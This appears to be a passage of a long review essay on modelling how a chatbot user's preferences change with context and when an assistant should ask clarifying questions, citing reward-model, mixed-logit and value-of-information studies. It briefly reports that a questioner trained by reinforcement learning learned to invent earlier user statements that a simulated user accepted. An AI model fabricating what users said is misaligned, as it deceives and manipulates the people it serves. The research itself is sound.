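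Łukawska and colleagues applied the model to 119,448 bicycle trips by 8,555 people in Copenhagen, recorded by GPS units in the cyclists' helmets. The context variables were darkness, trip purpose (practical or leisure), and rainfall in the past hour. On practical trips in daylight, cyclists disliked longer routes 25% more than on leisure trips. On practical trips in the dark, they avoided gravel almost as much as cobblestones on daytime leisure trips. Even a little rain considerably shifted the weight on distance.

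The model predicted the cyclist's actual route 40.66% of the time, compared with 38.43% for a mixed logit without context, and took 20% longer to estimate. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but it is hard to predict a choice among many similar routes, and the three facts the model uses about each trip leave out most of what a cyclist might consider.

The model applies the same shift to everybody in a given context. That is plausible for rain but much less so for work, where one user may want more detail and another, who spends the day in meetings, may want less. If the two kinds of user were equally common and shifted by equal amounts, their shifts would cancel, and the network would estimate that being at work has no effect. Łukawska and colleagues suggest also giving the network information about the person, so that the same context can affect people differently.

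### Rewards built from several objectives

Machine-learning researchers have developed a similar design using a *multi-objective reward*, which scores each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and brevity, and combines the scores with weights. The weights are a taste vector. If a gate computes them from the prompt, they can change smoothly from one request to the next.

Earlier reward models of this kind typically combined the scores by simple methods, such as a fixed weighted sum. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, lets the weights change with the prompt. It scores a response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The gate reads the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one:

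reward = sum over k of weight k(prompt) × score k(prompt, response)

Wang and colleagues wanted the weight on safety to be large for prompts that could easily lead to an unsafe response and small for requests for help with a math problem. They first trained the scores on human and machine ratings, then froze them and trained the gate on pairwise comparisons.

Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the response, so any set of non-negative weights would have favored long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each objective to remove the correlation. The user in the running example has a weight of −1 on warmth at work. A gate like ArmoRM's, which can't output negative weights, could express that only if one of the objectives rewarded a cool tone.

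On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A single Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, which supplied ArmoRM's underlying network, scored 83.6. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning problems and difficult chat comparisons. The two models differ in training data and length correction as well as in the gate, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the changing weights contributed. ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt, so two users who ask the same question get the same weights.

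*Reward factorization* instead gives each user a fixed set of weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn a handful of base reward functions from comparisons by many users, much as Barreto and colleagues learned their reward features. They then estimate each user's weights on these functions from 10 to 20 answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons from each to learn the weights and another 15 to evaluate them. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

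That is good evidence that a few weights can capture something real about a person, especially since the base functions came from simulated users. But someone who used the system both at work and at home would get a single set of weights that compromises between the two. Because the scores depend on the prompt, the system might still favor detail in answers about software. But it could not give detail a different weight when the user asks the same question at home instead of at work.

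*Variational reward factorization* also sets weights by person, but accounts for uncertainty about them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, represents each user by a normal distribution instead of a point, computed from a few of the user's past comparisons. The system then measures how far this distribution lies from each of several shared preference styles and gives the nearer styles more weight. In training, the approximation given above moves the predicted probability toward one half when the styles disagree about a pair of responses.

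On PRISM, a data set of conversations with people from many countries, the method predicted 61.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single reward model. Its lead was larger on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with diverse simulated preferences, where it scored 95.3% and the single model scored 90.4%. Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored only 81.1% on PersonalLLM users it hadn't trained on. This is worse than the single model and a reason for some caution about fixed weights estimated from little data.

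One case in the paper resembles a user with several contexts. Two PRISM users had each supplied ten comparisons. One user's choices concentrated on two styles and the other's spread across five, and the system assigned the second user a wider distribution. It also assigned a wider distribution to a user who had supplied only three comparisons, all consistent. The system therefore represents a person who wants different things at different times much like a person for whom it has little data. More comparisons would resolve the uncertainty about the user who supplied three, but not about the user whose choices varied. Lee and colleagues suggest weights that adapt to the query as future work.

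MixDPO brings mixed logit to the training of chatbots directly. (It is unrelated to the similarly named Mix-DPO, which trains several experts.) Ordinary direct preference optimization multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by a fixed number before applying the logistic function. Imai and colleagues make this number random. They learn its distribution from the data and average the resulting choice probabilities:

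loss = − average of log [ average over s of logistic( s × reward difference ) ]

In MixDPO, the multiplier s measures how strong a preference is. The mixture weights don't vary by person or prompt, because s has the same distribution for all of them. Since s is always positive, it can make a preference stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. The work-and-home user's preferences do reverse, so MixDPO can't represent the most important feature of that example.

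Within those limits, the results were mixed. On PRISM, responses from a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat a baseline 62.3% of the time when s followed a gamma distribution, compared with 51.1% with ordinary training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gamma distribution lowered that rate from 69.3% to 58.2%. A lognormal distribution gave a smaller gain on PRISM and a slight gain on the Anthropic data.

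In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) let the weights vary by both person and prompt. They start with several copies of a language model, each tuned for one objective, such as helpfulness or safety. A gate blends the copies' outputs at every layer of the network, using weights that depend on what the model is processing at that point. Kong and colleagues evolve a population of 20 or 40 gates instead of training just one. In each generation they combine and randomly alter the gates, then keep those that add most to the range of trade-offs the population covers. A user then states how much each objective matters, and the system picks the gate that scores best on those priorities.

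Among methods that let users adjust the trade-off without retraining, Evolutionary Soups achieved the highest average utility on all three tasks tested. Retraining a separate model for each preference did better on one of them. Letting the weights differ from layer to layer mattered a great deal, since a version that computed one set of weights from the prompt and used it at every layer was among the weakest. The system doesn't learn preferences from users' choices, so someone who wants different trade-offs at work and at home has to state a new preference each time they switch.

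None of these five systems uses a user's own choices to learn how that user's weights change with context. The context-aware mixed logit comes closest because it adds a context shift to a personal average, but the shift is the same for everyone. The obvious next step would be to combine it with reward factorization and give the gate both the context and the user's history as input. That gate would need data on many users, each in several contexts.

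### Mixing utilities or mixing probabilities

ArmoRM and MiCRo both use a gate to weight several components, but they combine them at different points in the calculation. MiCRo computes each profile's choice probability first and then averages the probabilities. ArmoRM averages the scores first and then applies the logistic function. With equal weights on the work and home profiles, the results are:

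- mixing probabilities: (0.953 + 0.119) / 2 = 0.536
- mixing utilities: logistic( (3 − 2) / 2 ) = logistic(0.5) = 0.622

These numbers are correct forecasts for two different users. The first user is at work half the time and at home half the time, and the system has no data on which context applies. The second has the halfway taste vector (0.5, 0) on every occasion, perhaps because they always write to colleagues who are also friends. Mixed logit can model both, because it shifts the taste vector by context before applying the logistic function and then averages the resulting probabilities over random deviations.

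The wrong kind of mixing distorts the weights a gate learns. When the first user's log doesn't record context, it shows only that A wins 53.6% of the comparisons. A gate that mixes utilities can match that figure only by giving the work profile a weight of 0.43, although the user is at work half the time. A developer therefore shouldn't read the gate's weights as estimates of how often each profile applies.

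The two kinds of mixing can also rank A and B differently. Mixing utilities ranks A above B when the work profile's weight exceeds 0.40, while mixing probabilities does so only above 0.457. Between these values, the user would pick B slightly more often, but A gives more utility on average because the preference for A at work is so strong.

A bigger difference appears when the system can serve a blend. To give the blend a chance, change the example so that each attribute has diminishing returns: an answer's score for detail or warmth is the square root of its amount. Answer C, with half of each, then scores 0.71 on both. Let the user also have milder tastes, with weights of (2, 0) at work and (0, 1) at home. Equal mixing of the utilities gives (1, 0.5), and the three answers come out as follows:

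| Answer | Utility at work | Utility at home | Utility with the mixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all detail | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, all warmth | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, half and half | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

A system that mixes utilities now serves C, which may be exactly right for a message to the colleague who is also a friend. If the user is either at work or at home and the gate can't tell which, C is a hedge. It is the best single answer under that uncertainty, but A would be better at work and B at home. The gate outputs equal weights in both situations, so the weights can't be used to tell whether the user wants a blend or the system lacks information.

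A model that mixes probabilities keeps the profiles separate. Equal weights mean that the system is unsure which profile applies, so it can gather more evidence, commit to one profile, or average the utilities itself and serve a compromise. But with only a work and a home profile, the model can't represent a user who truly wants C, and would treat that user's choices of C as noise.

Averaging utilities also requires the profiles to share a scale, and separately fitted profiles may not. In the original example, if the user's choices at home were twice as noisy, the home profile's fitted lead would shrink from −2 to −1. The average lead would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the work profile would gain influence only because the user had chosen less carefully at home.

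### When a continuum helps and when blends fail

Continuous models have their clearest advantage when context varies by degree, as rain and the formality of an audience do. Łukawska and colleagues simulated people whose weight on one attribute rose steeply as a context variable increased from zero and then leveled off. Their model recovered this curve well. With 50 choices per person, its error was about a fifth that of a mixed logit that included only whether the variable was present. The comparison favored their model because the mixed logit could estimate only a single constant shift, but a short list of profiles would face a similar difficulty.

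Continuous models may also work better in new contexts. The neural network in the context-aware model learns from many combinations of circumstances and can interpolate to a new one. In the simulation, it also extended the curve correctly beyond the range of the data, although this was an easy test because the true curve was almost flat there.

The gate of a latent class model can also assign weights in a new context, but the profiles limit which preferences those weights can produce. A user explaining a medical result to a worried parent, for example, may want an answer that is both detailed and warm. Every mixture of the work profile (2, −1) and the home profile (−1, 1) lies on the line between them, and the weights on detail and warmth are both positive only in a short stretch of that line, where they are small. At a 40% share of the work profile, for instance, the mixture is (0.2, 0.2).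 A model that can shift each weight separately can represent (1.5, 1), while a latent class model would need a third profile and enough choices to learn it.

Sharing data across people makes this flexibility practical. A system that has seen a new user only at work can make a reasonable first guess about their evenings at home if it has learned from thousands of others how tastes tend to change between the two. This is a limited advantage, because discrete profiles can pool data in the same way, and here too pooling depends on people's tastes changing in similar ways.

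The main objection to a continuous model is that a blend of preferences may suit no context. People's roles often have their own conventions, and mixing two conventions can be worse than following either one. A condolence note with a few bullet points, for example, would please nobody. A continuous model treats such intermediate preferences as ordinary, and a Gaussian mixing distribution makes them the most likely.

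Defenders can reply that a sharp gate can imitate classes. If the gate's score for the work profile exceeds its score for the home profile by 4, the usual exponential formula gives the work profile a weight of 0.98. The mixed taste vector is then (1.95, −0.96), which is practically the work profile. Kong and colleagues use a formula that allows weights of exactly 0 or 1, so the gate can select a single expert when that works best. Economists also have hybrids. *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) mentions models with a few latent classes and continuous variation within each.

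Blending also produces good answers in some cases. Kong and colleagues asked their system how to hack a computer network. It gave operational advice with all the weight on helpfulness and a bare refusal with all the weight on safety. With equal weights, it refused, explained that the activity was illegal, and pointed to legitimate resources on network security, which most people would probably consider the best of the three answers. An intermediate weighting can produce something better than a diluted version of both extremes if one answer can serve both objectives.

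The reply about sharp gates works only when the context identifies the profile. A gate can switch abruptly between taste vectors if its input includes the office network. But a question about heat pumps alone doesn't indicate which profile applies, so the best the gate can learn is an intermediate weight. For such requests, a continuous model gives the user at home much the same compromise as a single profile would.

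## The case for asking the user

When someone asks how a heat pump works, their past choices can show what they like at work, what they like at home and how often they are in each place, but not where they are now. A longer record would give a better estimate of how often they are in each place, but today's request would be just as ambiguous. The user knows where they are and can usually say so in a word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Value of Information* about a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget and the departure time. The user has to supply those facts, however capable the model is.

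Reading and answering a question takes effort, though, so a system should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its response enough to be worth that effort. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison.

### What a question is worth

The system first finds the expected utility of the best response it could give now. It then goes through the answers the user might give, finds the best response after each one, and averages the results according to how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the improvement:

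value = sum over answers y of [ P(y) × best expected utility after y ] − best expected utility now

Dong and colleagues reduce this value by a penalty for asking. Their system asks the question with the highest remaining value if that value is positive, and otherwise responds straight away.

For the work-and-home user, let p be the probability that the user is at work. The detailed answer A is worth 2 at work and −1 at home, or 3p − 1 on average. The warm answer B is worth −1 at work and 1 at home, or 1 − 2p on average. Asking "Is this for work?" and then serving the matching answer is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Without a question, B is the better choice up to p = 0.4 and A is better above it. The value of the question is therefore 3p up to 0.4 and 2 − 2p above it:

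| Probability of work (p) | Best answer without asking | Utility without asking | Utility after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | A or B | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | A | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

If the question itself imposes a loss of 0.25 on the user, asking is worthwhile when p is between about 0.08 and 0.875. The value of the answer equals the average loss from always serving the better of A and B, so both are largest at p = 0.4.

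A gate can supply p. When the gate uses the office network to give the work profile a probability of 0.9, asking is worth only 0.2, so the system should serve A without asking. Recent choices can also make a question unnecessary. In the hidden Markov model from earlier, the probability of work on the next occasion is 0.81 after one choice of A, and asking is worth 0.38. After a second A, asking is worth 0.245, which is just too little to justify the question.

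A question can remove uncertainty without being worth asking. With the earlier home tastes of (1, 0.5), A was the best answer in both places, so asking about the place would remove all the uncertainty about context but would not improve the answer. Partly for this reason, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticize the common practice of asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several hypotheses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis and compares the expected result of asking with that of acting at once.

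On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that tried to reduce uncertainty was nearly as accurate as REVOIR itself, but needed to ask noticeably more questions. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. All the users in these tests were simulated.

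The calculation also accounts for the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess of an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, with the same penalty per question. Their system kept asking longer in the medical version, whereas a fixed confidence threshold would treat the two alike. Across a range of tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did badly when the penalty was very high. At 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. A system with accurate beliefs would not do worse on average than one that asked nothing, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers.

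### Why a system that asks still needs profiles

Every number in the worked example came from the profiles. A system that didn't know the user prefers A at work and B at home would have no reason to ask where the user is instead of what the weather is like. Asking therefore supplements the latent class and mixed logit models but is a poor substitute for them.

Dong and colleagues combined the two in a flight-booking task. The system saw which flight a user had picked in each of five earlier rounds and had to predict the user's choice among three new flights that differed on eight features, such as price and number of stops. It could ask about whatever the earlier choices left unclear. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) provides similar evidence from language models, finding that clarification worked poorly when the model asked without first listing the possible interpretations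 of the request.

Most systems look only one question ahead, but *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that two questions may be valuable together even when neither is valuable alone. Suppose A is the right answer only if the user is at work and has time to read, and these are independent, each with probability 0.3. Learning that one is true raises the probability that A is right from 0.09 to 0.3. That is still below 0.4, so the system would serve B whatever the answer. But learning whether both are true is worth 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Asking both questions is therefore worthwhile even if each subtracts 0.1 from that value, yet a system that looks one question ahead would ask neither.

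The system also has to ask something the user can answer. An answer to "How much weight do you put on warmth?" would give the model exactly the information it needs, but few people could provide one. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming assistants, finds a tension between generic questions, which are easy to answer but give little guidance, and technical ones, which users can't answer. "Is this for work?" is easy to answer, but the study of beer drinkers suggests that knowing where someone is may not explain why they prefer something. Asking "Short or detailed?" would get closer to what the user wants.

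### A formal model of when to ask

One answer is often worth more than it seems because preferences go together. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyze this with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. Users in one group start with "no" on every preference and users in the other with "yes" on every one. Each preference then flips independently with the same probability, which is below one half. The system knows the sizes of the groups and the flip rate, but it can ask only about individual preferences and can't ask which group the user belongs to. After k questions, it guesses the remaining n − k preferences. The user's utility is

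U = n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

Asking a question therefore lowers utility by exactly as much as one correct guess raises it. Learning a single preference can never raise utility by more than that, so a question is worth asking only if the answer also improves the guesses about the user's other preferences. To maximize average utility, the system infers which group the user probably came from and uses that group's usual preferences to predict the rest.

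With ten preferences and a flip rate of 10%, the model gives these average utilities:

| Questions | Two equal groups | Groups of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 7.02 |

When the groups are the same size, asking one question is best. The answer identifies the user's group with 90% accuracy, so a second question isn't worth asking. But if the flip rate rises above a third, even the first question isn't worth asking, because the answer reveals too little about the other preferences. When one group is much larger, the system does best to assume that everybody belongs to it. With 30 preferences, Park and colleagues find that two questions can be best when the system is fairly, but not completely, sure of the user's group.

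In the 90% column, the system gets an average of nine out of ten preferences right for users in the large group but only one for users in the small group, a gap that the overall average hides. The same gap can occur between one user's contexts. If 90% of a user's requests come from work, a system that maximizes average utility may never ask the user, and will then serve them badly every time they are at home.

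Park and colleagues also let the designer care about inequality between users. At low flip rates, some aversion to inequality raises the optimal number of questions. Extreme aversion lowers it again in their model. Some users have unusual preferences that the system guesses wrong whatever it asks, so the questions only leave them worse off.

They then tried the idea on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. They treated each question as a loss of 0.3 of a correct guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine and then ten as aversion to inequality increased, and it didn't fall back because the loss per question was small enough for questions to benefit everybody. The best number clearly depends heavily on the size of this loss, which is an assumption in both the model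 and the sushi test.

### Systems that learn which questions to ask

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system on the same principle for users about whom it knows nothing. Before meeting any of them, the system, CAPE, learns from complete preference profiles of other people. It might learn, for example, that those who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. With each new user, it does the following:

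1. Start from the preferences that are typical for the task.
2. Ask about one preference, usually the one whose answer would reveal most about the user's preferences as a whole.
3. Update the estimates of all the preferences, including those it hasn't asked about.
4. Repeat until it has asked five questions, then predict the full profile and pass it to a language model, which writes the response.

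Bose and colleagues describe two versions of the method, one that treats users as a mixture of a few types and one that uses linear regression. They used the regression version in their main tests.

The tests covered medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. A typical user cared about two to four of the 15 preferences that CAPE could ask about. A score of 0 corresponds to a generic response, and 100 to a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the area. The trained model did so at most 28% of the time, and on the mathematical problems it asked every user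 the same questions.

The gain from asking looks smaller against a simpler baseline. Using the average preferences of other users, with no questions, scored about 75.5. Five questions added about five points, and a user might reasonably prefer to skip them. CAPE has no way to skip them when they aren't worthwhile, because it asks a fixed number of questions and doesn't account for the effort of answering them. A language model that was only told to ask informative questions scored about 25, far below the average profile, but it had no data on other people's preferences.

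Knowing how preferences correlate mattered more than choosing the best questions. When the researchers removed the correlations from CAPE, it scored close to the average profile however many questions it asked. With them, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and full knowledge, and five random ones closed 21%.

These results are about differences between people, but Bose and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with a familiar user whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations didn't reveal. The same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. To use CAPE for the work-and-home user, a developer would need profiles of how other people's preferences differ between those two places.

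Another approach is to train a language model to ask questions, using examples made by removing facts from complete profiles. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of people's taste in movies. A large model ordered the facts in each profile from general, such as favorite genres, to specific, such as favorite directors, and wrote a question for each fact. The researchers then deleted the facts one by one, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They paired each partial profile with the question about the fact just deleted, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to produce that question from the partial profile. In use, the model starts with an empty profile and fills it in by asking questions.

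In the test, the model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the rebuilt profile was then compared with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two measures of how much the wording of two texts overlaps. The model learned to go from general to specific questions, asking about genre and era early and about humor and special effects late.

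Starting with general questions can uncover a preference sooner. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated traveler who wanted restaurants in Mumbai but didn't mention avoiding spicy food. One model asked about cuisine, then about price and style, and discovered the preference with its third question. Another began with India's regional cuisines and discovered it only with its fifth.

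But the training method rewards the model for rebuilding the whole profile, including facts that would not change what the system recommends. A question about special effects counts as a success even if the user would get the same movie whatever the answer. For the work-and-home user, a developer could build profiles with separate entries for each context, and the model would probably learn to ask which one applies. It would still need a rule like the one above for deciding when to stop asking.

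### How people respond to being asked

Most of these systems have been tested only on simulated users, who never get impatient or careless. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car, or arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away.

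Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but the participant could choose between installing it personally and having someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Two of the three recommendations each person saw contained a deliberate error that broke a fixed requirement. The assistant always respected the preference it had just asked about. It might honor a wish to install the lock personally but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive.

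People who were asked questions rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those whose assistant didn't ask, and generally disagreed that answering took much extra effort. Requests to change a recommendation because of preference fell from 19% of cases to 11%. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because the assistant that didn't ask picked among the preferences at random, and a system with even a rough profile would have guessed better.

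The participants who had answered questions also became less careful. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was in the other part. They also pointed out the error less often in the parts they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%).

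Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used their answer. Another explanation, which the study can't rule out, is that a paragraph looks better to people when it matches a preference they stated. In either case, an assistant that asks "Short or detailed?" and gets the length right may make its user less likely to notice a mistake in the content. Developers could have the system check the parts it tailored to the user's reply more thoroughly. This seems better than avoiding questions, since people also accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged when the assistant asked, compared with 61% when it didn't.

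### The burden of repeated questions

Critics of asking can point out that simply telling a model to ask more may produce bad questions. Current models tend to answer first unless instructed otherwise. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who would answer its queries. Without special instructions, the model made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and repeated a question 0.12 times. When told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, it made only 0.28 wrong assumptions but repeated questions 1.83 times, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a bad question fell from 32% to 25%. More careful instructions, refined by studying the model's mistakes, raised it to 39%. Much of the burden therefore comes from bad questions, which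 better design can reduce.

Even good questions become tiresome if they come with every message. The user in the earlier example stays in the same context from one message to the next with probability 0.9. If the user answers "work", the probability of work at the next message is 0.9, and asking again is worth only 0.2. If the user answers "home", the probability of work at the next message is 0.1, and asking again is worth 0.3. With a penalty of 0.25 per question, the rule would then repeat the question immediately, which no sensible person would do. A fixed penalty is too simple, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and the penalty should probably rise with each repetition.

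On the other hand, one answer can help with several later messages, and the calculation includes only the first, so it underestimates the value of asking early. A system could ask once at the start of a session, remember the answer, and ask again only after a long gap or when the user makes a choice that doesn't fit the earlier answer.

The effect of a question also depends on its timing and placement. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research that found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. In a small study of health conversations, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), six of 11 participants preferred an assistant that asked about their circumstances. But when that assistant placed its questions inside or after long answers, only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they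 were rhetorical.

Finally, some users need fewer questions than others. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that a request may be ambiguous from one user and clear from another. Someone who uses the chatbot only at work should never be asked where they are, and a system with a profile of that user can avoid asking.

### Unreliable answers and leading questions

People may also say one thing and choose another. A user might ask for a detailed answer and then skim it, or tap the first option to get on with the task. Such mismatches may reflect changing tastes or noise. A system can allow for them by treating the user's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. If work and home are equally likely and the user's answer about the context is wrong with probability e, the value of the question falls from 1 to 1 − 2.5e. The value is 0.75 if one answer in ten is wrong, and 0.25 if three in ten are,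 which only just covers the cost of asking. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in a user's preferences, derives a similar rule for a system that acts on whatever the user says. Such a system should ask only if the probability of error without asking exceeds the cost of the question plus the error rate of the answers.

If the user's answers are right nine times in ten, an answer of "work" gives the work profile a probability of 0.9, while a single observed choice of A over B gives it 0.889. By this measure, a fairly reliable answer is about as informative as one observed choice, so it shouldn't outweigh a run of recent choices that favor a different profile.

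A question can also influence its own answer. For example, "Would you like the usual detailed version?" encourages the user to say yes. Bose and colleagues found an extreme case when they used reinforcement learning to train a questioner with a simulated user who elaborated on each answer. The questioner learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. A real person would be more likely to object, but the lapses in checking that Zheng and colleagues observed suggest that people won't do so reliably.

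Better wording should help reduce bias. The questions in that study offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each, so neither looked like the expected choice. Developers can also avoid training a questioner on how readily people agree with it. Asking the work-and-home user about a fact, such as who will read the response, is probably less prone to bias than asking about taste.

### Offering two versions or stating an assumption

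The system can also show the user both A and B and let them choose. Their choice reveals something about the context, as an answer to a question would, and they get the response at the same time. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that the expected utility of a set of options is closely related to the value of a question.

Offering both versions can be slightly better than asking whether the user is at work or at home. The logit model predicts that the user will pick B at work about 5% of the time and A at home about 12% of the time. On McFadden's interpretation, these exceptions have reasons that the system didn't record. A user who sees both answers can act on those reasons, which isn't possible after only saying "work". When the two contexts are equally likely, offering both versions is worth 1.09 before subtracting the effort of reading them,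 compared with 1.0 for asking the question.

However, the user's effort grows quickly with the length and number of drafts. Two long reports are harder to compare than two short drafts, and covering every combination of ten independent yes-or-no preferences would require 1,024 versions. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) analyzes the trade-off shoppers face between describing what they want more precisely and looking through more recommendations. In its model, doing some of both is sometimes best if the assistant draws its recommendations directly from its beliefs about the shopper. If the assistant can also adjust how closely the recommendations follow the shopper's description, the best policy is to rely entirely on whichever takes the shopper less effort.

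The assistant can instead answer and state its assumption, which is less of a burden than asking first: "I've assumed this is for work. Would you like a shorter version?" OpenAI recommends this in many cases. Under its rules for its models, as *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces them, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and that an assumption the user can correct may be better. Under the same rules, the assistant should usually attempt an answer unless a mistake would be too harmful or the request is too unclear.

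In the example, suppose the system serves A, states its assumption, and lets the user correct it at a cost of r. The user needs to correct it only when at home, so stating the assumption beats asking if (1 − p) × r is less than the cost of the question. If that cost is 0.25, r must be below 0.5 when p is 0.5, and below 1.25 when p is 0.8. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell.

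Relying on the user to correct a wrong guess works only if the user notices the mistake and can still do something about it. Someone reading about heat pumps can easily ask for a shorter explanation. If the assistant writes and sends a message to a client, a correction may come too late, so the assistant has a much stronger reason to ask first.

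## Is the variation preference or noise?

Separate profiles, shifting weights and questions about context are useful only if the user's tastes really change. If the user has one set of tastes and sometimes clicks carelessly, the log will still contain a mixture of choices, and a system designed to detect separate work and home profiles will often infer both from it.

### The case for a single profile

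Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. When behavior changes, they look for a change in prices, incomes or skills. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a growing taste. Stigler and Becker argue that their tastes stay the same, but practice increases the appreciation they get from each hour of listening, so they consume more of it.

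The variation may also be noise, since people make mistakes and flexible models fit them. If a user is indifferent between A and B and chooses five times at work and five times at home, there is an 11% chance that the counts of A will differ by three or more, for example four at work and one at home. If the system also checks ten unrelated features that each split the choices in half, such as the device or the time of day, more than half of such users will show a gap that large on at least one of them.

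Fitting this chance variation is harmful when the user has a real preference. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds in every context, so the user picks A 73% of the time. In five choices at home, the user will pick B more often than A about 12% of the time, and a separate home profile would then give the wrong answer. Pooling all ten choices roughly halves that risk.

Stigler and Becker's argument helps the sceptic less than it seems to. In their theory, people have stable tastes for final products, which they make by combining purchases with time and skill. A chatbot's answer is more like one of the purchases. A user may want to do good work and have restful evenings all year round, and a detailed answer helps with the first but gets in the way of the second. The user's basic tastes stay the same while the weights on detail and warmth change, and the system has to learn those weights.

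Their theory is useful as a reminder that a user's preferences can change as their skill grows. Someone who wanted long explanations of a program in January and short ones in June may have learned how to use it. That change is lasting, so the system shouldn't keep the January preferences as a second profile that might apply again next week.

The sceptic's stronger argument is therefore the one about error.

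### Preferences formed at the moment of choice

Many psychologists doubt that people have fixed preferences around which their answers vary by error. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) describes a view that emerged from two decades of research, that people often construct their preferences while answering. Part of the evidence is preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce different answers. For instance, someone may choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale.

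Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, list studies in which people's reported preferences varied with the instructions, the visual background, the social environment and how the information was framed.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, review evidence that the relative appeal of two options often depends on whether a third is available. Adding an option can even increase the share of people who choose one of the original ones. For example, if a chatbot showed a third, very long answer next to A and B, A might seem reasonably concise. "Context" in their paper means the set of options, whereas in the work-and-home example it means the user's circumstances.

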